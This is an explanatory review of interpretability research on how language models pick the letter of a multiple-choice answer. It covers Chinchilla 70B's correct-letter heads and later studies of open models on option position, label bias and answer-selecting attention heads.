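A large model gives the right letter in two steps. Some heads bring information about the right option's text to the last position, and others use it to find that option's letter and copy it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, traced both kinds of head in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, which has nearly 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They call the second kind correct-letter heads.

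### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. To find the circuit, Lieberum and colleagues kept six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. A sociology prompt looks like this, with the options shortened:

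| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence | A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions about Sociology. |
| Question | Marx proclaimed that religion would disappear when: |
| Options | (A) church attendance fell below 15% (B) people believed more in science (C) a socialist revolution made capitalist ideology unnecessary (D) moral individualism took hold |
| Ending | Answer: ( |

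The open bracket at the end makes a bare letter the natural next token. Without it, the model would split its probability among near-identical tokens, such as the letter with a space before it or a full stop after it.

Lieberum and colleagues first measured the accuracy of three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, with five solved examples before each question. They scored each model once on the letter and once on the text of the right option. Guessing would score 25%.

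| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model scores 32% by text but hardly better than chance by letter, while the 70B model does about equally well either way. This suggests that choosing the letter is a separate ability, which the 7B model lacks. But the 7B model's text score is only seven points above chance, so it has little knowledge to express by letter.

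A second test, which needs no outside knowledge, quotes a word fragment, such as "concent", and asks which of four options matches it. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models' loss equalled that of a uniform guess among four letters, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. So they predicted that the answer would be A, B, C or D, but not which one, even though the question contained the answer. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network to learn.

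### Which components choose the letter

To find the components that favour the right letter over the other three, the researchers adapted direct logit attribution. For a component with output $f(p)$ at the last position of prompt $p$, they computed

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p), \qquad \Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta(p) - \underset{ABCD}{\text{mean}}\;\Delta(p)$$

Here $W_U^{ABCD}$ contains the four rows of the unembedding matrix for the letters A, B, C and D. Chinchilla's last normalisation divides by $\text{RMS}_p$, the root mean square of the final residual stream. The component's net direct effect is the entry of $\Delta_{\text{net}}$ for the right letter.

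In this invented example, the right answer is B.

| Component | A | B | C | D | Mean | Net effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a head that favours B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| an MLP that favours any letter | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The MLP helps the model answer with a letter at all, but its net effect is zero, just as the logit difference in IOI cancels a general push towards names. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have counted the MLP's contribution. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components early on, but left them aside because they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over another.

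Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. These 45 components are about 0.9% of all the heads and MLPs. The 80% excludes components whose effect on the right letter is consistently negative, so it is a share of the support for that letter, not of the final margin.

To test the 45 components together, the researchers ran a patching experiment. They ran the model on one prompt, inserted the components' outputs from a second prompt with its own right answer, and scored the result against the second prompt's answer. This recovered most of the loss and accuracy of a normal run on the second prompt, so the 45 components are enough to carry the choice of letter to the output. They may not be the whole circuit, because their outputs already reflect what earlier components computed.

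The methods from GPT-2 small thus still worked on a much larger model. But in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a post introducing the paper, Nanda calls the search "a many month manual slog" and says it left him slightly more optimistic about studying small models instead.

### Correct-letter heads and their neighbours

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where each head attends from the last position. They weighted each attention value by the length of the value vector at that token, since a head can attend strongly to a token and still pass on almost nothing from it. The counts below come from their plots of individual heads. Lieberum and colleagues warn that the boundaries between groups are not sharp.

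| Group | Heads | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | 6 | the label of the right option |
| Single-letter | 9 | one fixed label |
| Uniform | 3 | all four labels about equally |
| Amplification | 11 | the last few tokens of the prompt |
| Other | 3 | varies; one attends to the label after the right one |

The correct-letter heads fit the definition of a mover head, and the token they copy is the label. One of them, head 40.62 (L40 H62 in the paper's notation), has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. The researchers suppose that the amplification heads strengthen information already present near the end of the prompt, but their only evidence is the heads' late position and attention patterns.

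It is less clear how the single-letter heads got onto the list. Suppose a head always adds 4 to the logit of "B". Its net effect on the right letter is +3 when B is right and −1 otherwise, so it averages zero if the four letters are right equally often. A single-letter head among the 45 must therefore respond somewhat to the answer, or its letter must have been right unusually often in the 128 prompts. Lieberum and colleagues write that most of these heads do not seem to behave differently depending on the answer, although several together might. Nanda, however, describes one as attending to B if B is correct. In a reply under the post, a member of the team mentions a hunch, which the team never investigated, that some single-letter heads are early forms of correct-letter heads.

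The MLPs specialise too. Most of the 13 contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, but contribute little or even do harm for the other letters.

### How the right option reaches the query

In the prompt, the label "(B)" comes before the text of option B, so the key at "B" can't contain information about whether option B is right. This suggests that the query selects the right letter, as with the colours in GPT-2 medium's task and the objects in Llama-7B's boxes.

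A head can get around this constraint because a label can hold information about earlier options. Lieberum and colleagues describe a head that gives no attention to any label after the right option, and otherwise gives a label more attention the more wrong options precede it. If C is right, the label A follows no wrong options, B follows one and C follows two, while D comes after the right option and gets no attention. So the head attends most to C without any information about the answer in its query. They think head 30.45 may use a variant of this method.

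To see which heads feed the correct-letter heads' queries, they used path patching from each component's output at the last position and measured the attention to the right and wrong letters. Six heads had the strongest effects:

- Heads 19.51, 24.18 and 26.20 attend to the last tokens of the right option's text. Lieberum and colleagues call them content gatherers. They sometimes split their attention between two options, which may reflect the model's uncertainty.
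- Heads 26.32, 32.26 and 35.56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. The researchers speculate that they clean up or strengthen the signal from the first three.

Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had the most consistent effect. These heads read from the options, while the content gatherers in GPT-2 medium's colour task, which have a similar role, read from the words of the question.

It is unknown how the model condenses each option into its last token, or how the content gatherers pick out the right one. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the gatherers' query might hold a compressed version of the question, which would match the option most similar to it, but they call this speculation.

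Copying also requires the value at a label to identify the letter. The researchers tested this by applying a correct-letter head's OV matrix and then the unembedding to the residual stream at each label at successive depths, much as the copy score does. The resulting boost to the label's own letter grew steadily through the network and depended little on which option was right. Most of it came from many MLPs, mainly after layer 15, each contributing a small part, and the MLPs involved differed between correct-letter heads. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the name movers already had copy scores above 95% on vectors taken just after the first MLP.

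### When direct and total effects disagree

Lieberum and colleagues also measured total effects. They patched each of the 45 components separately from one prompt into another and recorded the net change in the logit of the first prompt's correct letter. The two measures often gave conflicting results.

The difference between direct and total effects is clearest in head 24.18, which has a small direct effect and a very large total effect, as one would expect of a head that works by steering the correct-letter heads. The two components with the largest direct effects have much smaller total effects. The researchers have no satisfying explanation for this. Later components may reduce logits that are too large, or mixing activations from two prompts may disrupt the model. Backup behaviour could also hide part of a component's effect, and the Chinchilla 7B experiments described earlier did find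 later layers compensating for ablated ones.

Each component's total effect varied widely across 1,024 prompts. Head 30.26 had a median total effect of zero but a significant effect on some prompts. When B was the right answer, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect, which means that inserting an output from a prompt where B was right made the model favour B less. Lieberum and colleagues don't know why. They had considered dropping components with a low total effect from the list, since later components might cancel what such a component writes, but decided against it because of these results.

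The evidence for the list of 45 is therefore their direct effects, plus the test that patched all of them at once. That test is good evidence for the group but gives little information about any single member.

### Three dimensions for four labels

From 1,024 prompts, Lieberum and colleagues collected each correct-letter head's query at the last position and its keys at the four labels. They split each query and key into an average ($\bar q$, $\bar k$) and a deviation from it ($\tilde q$, $\tilde k$). The attention score is then a sum of three parts:

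$$q \cdot k = q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \tilde k$$

The first part is the same at every label, so it can't favour one over another. The second would identify the right letter if the keys alone recorded it, as in the mechanism that counts wrong options. The third would do so if the query and key had to match. On prompts balanced across the four right answers, only the third part identified the right letter, in all six heads. This is evidence against the counting mechanism for these heads, because that mechanism needs only a fixed query. Since the heads attend almost only to labels, the researchers suppose that the average query instead distinguishes labels from all other tokens.

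They then applied singular value decomposition to the deviations of the queries and keys together, to find the directions along which these vary most. Three directions captured 65 to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys, depending on the head, and 80 to 90% of the variance in the values. When they reduced the queries, keys and values to three dimensions, the heads' direct effect hardly changed. When they patched attention weights into another prompt, weights computed from the three-dimensional queries and keys had the same effect as weights computed from the full vectors. The remaining variance seems to play no part in choosing among A, B, C and D.

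Four labels also need at most three dimensions, because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space once we subtract their average, as the corners of a tetrahedron do. In head 40.62 the keys form a tetrahedron, with a tight cluster for each letter at its own corner, and the queries for a given right answer point towards the matching corner. The queries are much more spread out than the keys, perhaps because the model is unsure of some answers. The pattern is less clear across all the heads, each of which has at least two letters whose clusters overlap. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, later found a similar tetrahedron in the output of an answer-choosing head in Llama-3.

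The compression shows that the heads need little information, but it doesn't identify that information. The second option in ordinary multiple-choice questions is always B, so these questions can't distinguish a subspace that encodes "second item in the list" from one that encodes "the letter B".

### The second item or the letter B?

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encodes the "Nth item in a list". They tested this by changing the prompts and repeating the attention experiment with the three dimensions they had found on ordinary questions. If the subspace encodes list position, it should still work with new labels as long as the options keep their order, but if it encodes particular letters, it should not.

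| Change to the prompt | Attention from three dimensions, compared with full attention |
|---|---|
| none | same effect |
| full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | no significant difference |
| no opening sentence | no significant difference |
| random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | clearly worse, but recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | no clear test, because the model does the task poorly |

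The result for random capitals falls between the two predictions. Part of the subspace carries over to letters other than A, B, C and D. But the full vectors worked better than the three dimensions on the new labels, so the heads also use directions there that the ordinary questions had not revealed. The researchers also tried random letters in alphabetical order, such as M, N, O, P, but do not discuss that case separately.

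The test with number labels was inconclusive. The prompt had to change in other ways too, because "(1)" would have been a single token. The labels became "1:", and the ending became "The correct number is number". Chinchilla did badly even in an unaltered run, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In an informal check, the heads' values at the numbers looked intact, but the heads attended to the numbers almost not at all, so they seem to fail at matching rather than copying.

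Lieberum and colleagues compared the new queries and keys with the clusters from ordinary questions. The keys mostly pointed in nearly the same directions as before. The queries pointed in roughly similar directions, with a cosine similarity usually above 0.6. The new queries and keys differed mainly in length, with both closer to their averages for random letters and closer still for numbers.

The lengths of the query and keys matter because the softmax turns small differences in score into weak preferences. Suppose that in an ordinary question the right label scores 3 and each of the other three scores −1, as happens when the keys form a regular tetrahedron. Ignoring all other tokens, the right label gets $e^3 / (e^3 + 3e^{-1})$, or about 95% of the attention. If the query and keys each shrink to half their length, the scores become 0.75 and −0.25, and the right label's share falls to about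 48%. Although the directions are unchanged, the head now copies the three wrong letters combined about as much as the right one.

This would fit a model that represents order in general, but more weakly for unfamiliar labels. Lieberum and colleagues point out that Chinchilla's training data probably included many lists labelled A to D and few labelled, say, X, P, B, G. Alternatively, the queries and keys could encode both the place in the list and the identity of the letter. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

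They do partly rule out a third, in which the query selects a particular position in the text, such as the 110th token. The two prompts in each patching experiment were sampled independently and differed in length, so their labels were at different positions. If the heads relied on absolute position, attention computed on one prompt should have worked poorly on the other.

A stronger test would put the two features in conflict by shuffling the labels, so that the second option is labelled, say, D. A head that tracks the second item and a head that tracks the letter B would then attend to different places. Nanda mentions shuffling the labels as a way to track the "line labelled B" feature, but the paper's list of changes doesn't include it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) later relabelled the options in two smaller models and found that order mattered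 more in one, while order and letter were entangled in the other.

A model may not rely on a single feature to choose the letter. According to one comment under Nanda's post, we should expect a model to use "Nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it" together if all of them help. According to another, training doesn't push a model to distinguish an item's position from its label if the second choice is always labelled B. On this view, getting a clean answer would require changing the training data, for example by randomising the labels, and not just running a better experiment on the finished model.

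### What a program would leave out

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write a correct-letter head as a short program. The program reads an item number at each label and the correct item's number at the last position, finds the label where the two match, and raises the logit of the token there. It is the ordinary attention computation with the keys renamed "item numbers", the query "correct item number", and the values "token identities".

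The names in the program are too general. "Item numbers" should work the same whether the options are labelled A to D, V to Z or 1 to 4, but they don't. Similarly, the three dimensions that capture the values for A to D do badly on other labels. The program also doesn't predict how the head would behave on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, where differences in the vectors' length and direction could decide the outcome. The researchers conclude that such programs may be enough for a rough account of how a circuit works, but that a detailed account probably has to use the vectors and matrices themselves.

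They limit their account to the kind of prompt they tested. On the word-fragment questions they found largely the same components in the same groups, so the heads are not specific to MMLU's subject matter. They did not examine what the heads do on ordinary text, where a correct-letter head might have a broader function.

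## Do letter-choosing heads in other models work the same way?

Open models released since Chinchilla also seem to select an option before they retrieve its letter, and a few attention heads are responsible for most of this process. It is less clear that these heads match Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, because the later studies mostly measured something other than attention to the labels.

### Settling the answer, then raising its letter

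Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied three open models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a short passage) and a task of their own called Colors. A Colors prompt states the answer, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and then lists four labelled colours. All three models could write the colour itself without error, so mistakes on the labelled version come from the multiple-choice format. Each question appeared in twelve versions, with the right answer in each of the four places under each of three sets of labels (A to D, 1 to 4, and Q, Z, R, X).

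To find which layer determines a model's answer, they took a question whose right answer was A and patched in the last position's residual stream from a version where the answer was B. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. Patching earlier layers left the answer at A, apart from a small effect at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag, and patching later ones changed it to B. A single head accounted for the effect of layer 24.

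They also applied the unembedding matrix to the intermediate vectors to see when the right letter's logit rises. The largest increases came at layers 26 and 29, after the answer was settled. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters about equally, while the attention heads separated the right letter from the rest. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter. Some of these heads favoured particular letters, like the single-letter heads in Chinchilla.

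The heads in layers 26 to 29 are therefore candidates for correct-letter heads. The head in layer 24 looks more like the Chinchilla heads that steer correct-letter heads, since it determines the answer before any letter stands out. But both methods measure what a head writes, not where it attends, so they don't show that the later heads copy from the labels.

### Unfamiliar labels and the Nth-item account

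Lieberum and colleagues guessed that Chinchilla's correct-letter heads represent the right option as the "Nth item in a list". Wiegreffe and colleagues separated an option's place from its label by patching between prompts that had the right answer in the same place but used different labels, A to D in one and 1 to 4 in the other. The decisive layer changed from 24 to 29. They suggest that layer 24 may carry the right option's place and layer 29 the label found there, so the Nth-item account would involve two steps.

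When the options were labelled with the random letters Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D in earlier layers. They switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The ordinary letters may serve as default names for positions in a list. But the models do not need this intermediate step, because with the labels 1 to 4 the probability of A to D stayed negligible.

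Wong and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to identify the right option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then shuffled the labels but left the options in order, so that an option's place no longer matched its letter. In the middle layers, at the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the right option's place but not its letter. In late layers, near the end of the prompt, they could identify its letter but not its place. This favours the view that the models work out the place first and the letter second.

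A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Patching the probe's directions at that last line break hardly changed the answer, but patching them at the final open bracket did change it. Another probe found a simpler signal earlier in the prompt, a single direction at the line break after each option that marks whether the option is right. Moving this mark to a wrong option shifted the answer 75 to 87% of the way in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen.

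Wong and colleagues infer that the mark is tied to the label, because the patch worked between options with the same label but not between options with the same text. But the option with the right text is right in both prompts, so patching between options with the same text replaced one mark of correctness with another, which would change nothing. The experiment is better evidence that the model uses such a mark than that the mark is tied to the label.

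Training may influence whether a model uses position. In a synthetic task of matching colours and shapes, *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that text-only models retrieved an item by its position, while models also trained on images used its colour or shape.

### Why the options must come after the evidence

If a model marks the right option while reading the list, it must have read the relevant evidence by then. Ok and Lee (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, using reading-comprehension questions and 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options. It was 54.5% when the passage came after them, close to the accuracy with no passage.

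Since tokens cannot attend to later ones, options that precede the passage cannot record whether they fit it. Three interventions support this explanation:

- With the passage first, blocking the options' attention to it lowered accuracy to 42.5%.
- With the passage last, replacing the options' vectors with those from the better order raised accuracy by 6.0 points.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

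The last position can attend to both the passage and the options, whichever comes first. The heads that choose an answer there must therefore rely heavily on information the model has already stored at the options.

The order made a difference of 9.9 points when the right answer was D and 22.4 points when it was A. Ok and Lee attribute this to D being closer to the passage. But none of the four options can attend to the passage, and a tendency to answer D without evidence would produce the same pattern.

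### Reading the choice from a single head

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, read a model's choice from these line breaks without using its output. For one attention head, the query-key score of option $i$ is

$$S_i = q_{\text{END}}^\top k_{t_i}$$

where $q_{\text{END}}$ is the head's query at the last position and $k_{t_i}$ is its key at the line break after option $i$. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. The score leaves out the rotary position embedding, a rotation that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, so the highest-scoring line break need not be the one that receives the most attention.

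One study tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, on four benchmarks. Each question had four real options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. For each benchmark, the researchers picked the head with the best score on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The best heads were in the middle layers, and a few worked well on every benchmark, including heads 16.19 and 17.26 in LLaMA3.1-8B.

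The largest gain came from LLaMA3.1-70B on HaluDialogue, a test of choosing a suitable reply in a conversation. The model answered 18.9% of questions correctly, while its best head answered 68.7% correctly. Random choice among six options would score 16.7%, so the model's output was a very poor measure of what it could work out. For LLaMA3-70B on MMLU, the head scored 74.5%, slightly below the model's 75.3%.

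The LLaMA3.1-8B results help explain where the gains come from. One column shows results with PriDe, which estimates how strongly a model prefers each label and corrects for that preference.

| Benchmark | Model's own answers | Own answers after PriDe | Best head | Own answers with five solved examples | Best head with five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
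| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% |

On HellaSwag, the head beat the model by almost 25 points, but correcting for the model's bias toward certain labels or adding five examples removed nearly all of that advantage. So the model often had enough information to pick the right option but failed to turn it into the right letter, partly because of that bias. On MMLU, though, the same correction lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the best head scored 33.6%.

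Choosing the best head also requires some questions with known answers, which aren't needed when using the model's own output. When Tulchinskii and colleagues instead combined heads chosen on a simple word-matching task, the combined heads scored 49.1% on HellaSwag and did no better than the model's own answers on HaluDialogue.

Tulchinskii and colleagues call these "select-and-copy" heads, but their score tests only the selection, because it uses the query and key and doesn't measure what the head writes. A head that attends to the end of the right option's text resembles a content gatherer in Chinchilla more than a correct-letter head. Label tokens were almost useless as keys when the prompt had no solved examples, but worked well for certain heads when it had five, so they suspect that there are several types of select-and-copy head.

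Removing every head that scored above chance brought LLaMA3.1-8B's accuracy close to random guessing. In two fine-tuned models, removing the same number of randomly chosen heads sometimes lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Changing the label symbols made LLaMA2-7B's best heads less accurate but affected those in LLaMA3-8B much less.

### Copying different kinds of label

Attention to the option labels themselves varies with the symbols used as labels. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, studied seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They found a set of heads that attend strongly to the option labels and measured the margin in attention between the top two labels. A large margin means the heads attend much more to one label than to any other. The table shows the results on V\*Bench,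 a set of questions about high-resolution images.

| Labels | Attention margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% |
| uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% |
| names of Greek letters | 0.620 | 76.7% |
| numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy is 0.93, and the same heads gave a similar correlation on a second dataset. Each correlation rests on only four or five sets of labels. The researchers did not intervene on the heads, so the margin may not cause the accuracy. A model that is surer of its answer might also attend more decisively. The Greek names did better than numbers although they are rare as option labels, which suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

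Tokenizers can also remove the token that a copying head needs, since some turn "(A" into one token and leave no bare "A" in the prompt. With such formats, accuracy fell by an average of 43.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and 18.3% in Qwen2-VL, but did not fall in Qwen2.5-VL or Phi-4. Some models can evidently recover the letter from the fused token, perhaps as Chinchilla's MLPs do, by gradually building up the letter's identity at each label.

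### Is the bias towards a letter or a place?

Researchers disagree about whether models prefer certain labels or certain places in the list of options. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work in which label preference outweighs place preference, work that found a preference for "A" in 43 models even when the options were in random order, and work that found a preference for later options. It also cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering the options lowered performance by 13 to 75%.

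In a two-step process, bias can arise both when the model picks an option and when it produces the letter. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a fairly strong preference for "A" at layer 20, possibly because that token is common in text. From layer 22 onwards, the model treated the four letters much alike.

Both biases also appear when models write questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models most often put the right answer at "A", while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured "B". Removing the labels strengthened most models' preference for the first position.

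### What small models can do

Among the Chinchilla models that Lieberum and colleagues tested in 2023, only the 70B model could choose letters reliably. Newer models can do this at far smaller sizes. Tulchinskii and colleagues gave models instructions but no solved examples, and measured 59.5% accuracy on MMLU for Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 29.2% for LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. Qwen's score is well above chance, though these figures are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's, which came from prompts with four options and five solved examples.

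Olmo 7B learned to choose the right letter on the Colors task early in training. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested copies of the model saved during training and found that accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, while some of these copies still did poorly on harder benchmarks. The gap between the right letter's logit and the others kept growing long after step 100,000.

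Choosing letters therefore does not require a 70-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with Lieberum and colleagues' explanation that the smaller Chinchilla models were trained on too few multiple-choice questions, but doesn't prove it. Newer models differ from Chinchilla 7B in many other ways, and size may still affect how soon a model learns to choose letters.

Larger models are not always less sensitive to label format. On V\*Bench, Rosenthal and colleagues compared each model's best and worst results across 48 formats. The gap shrank from 9.1 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 2.7 in the 32B version, but grew from 3.9 points in Gemma-3-4B to 5.9 in Gemma-3-27B. It was 4.2 points in both GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini.
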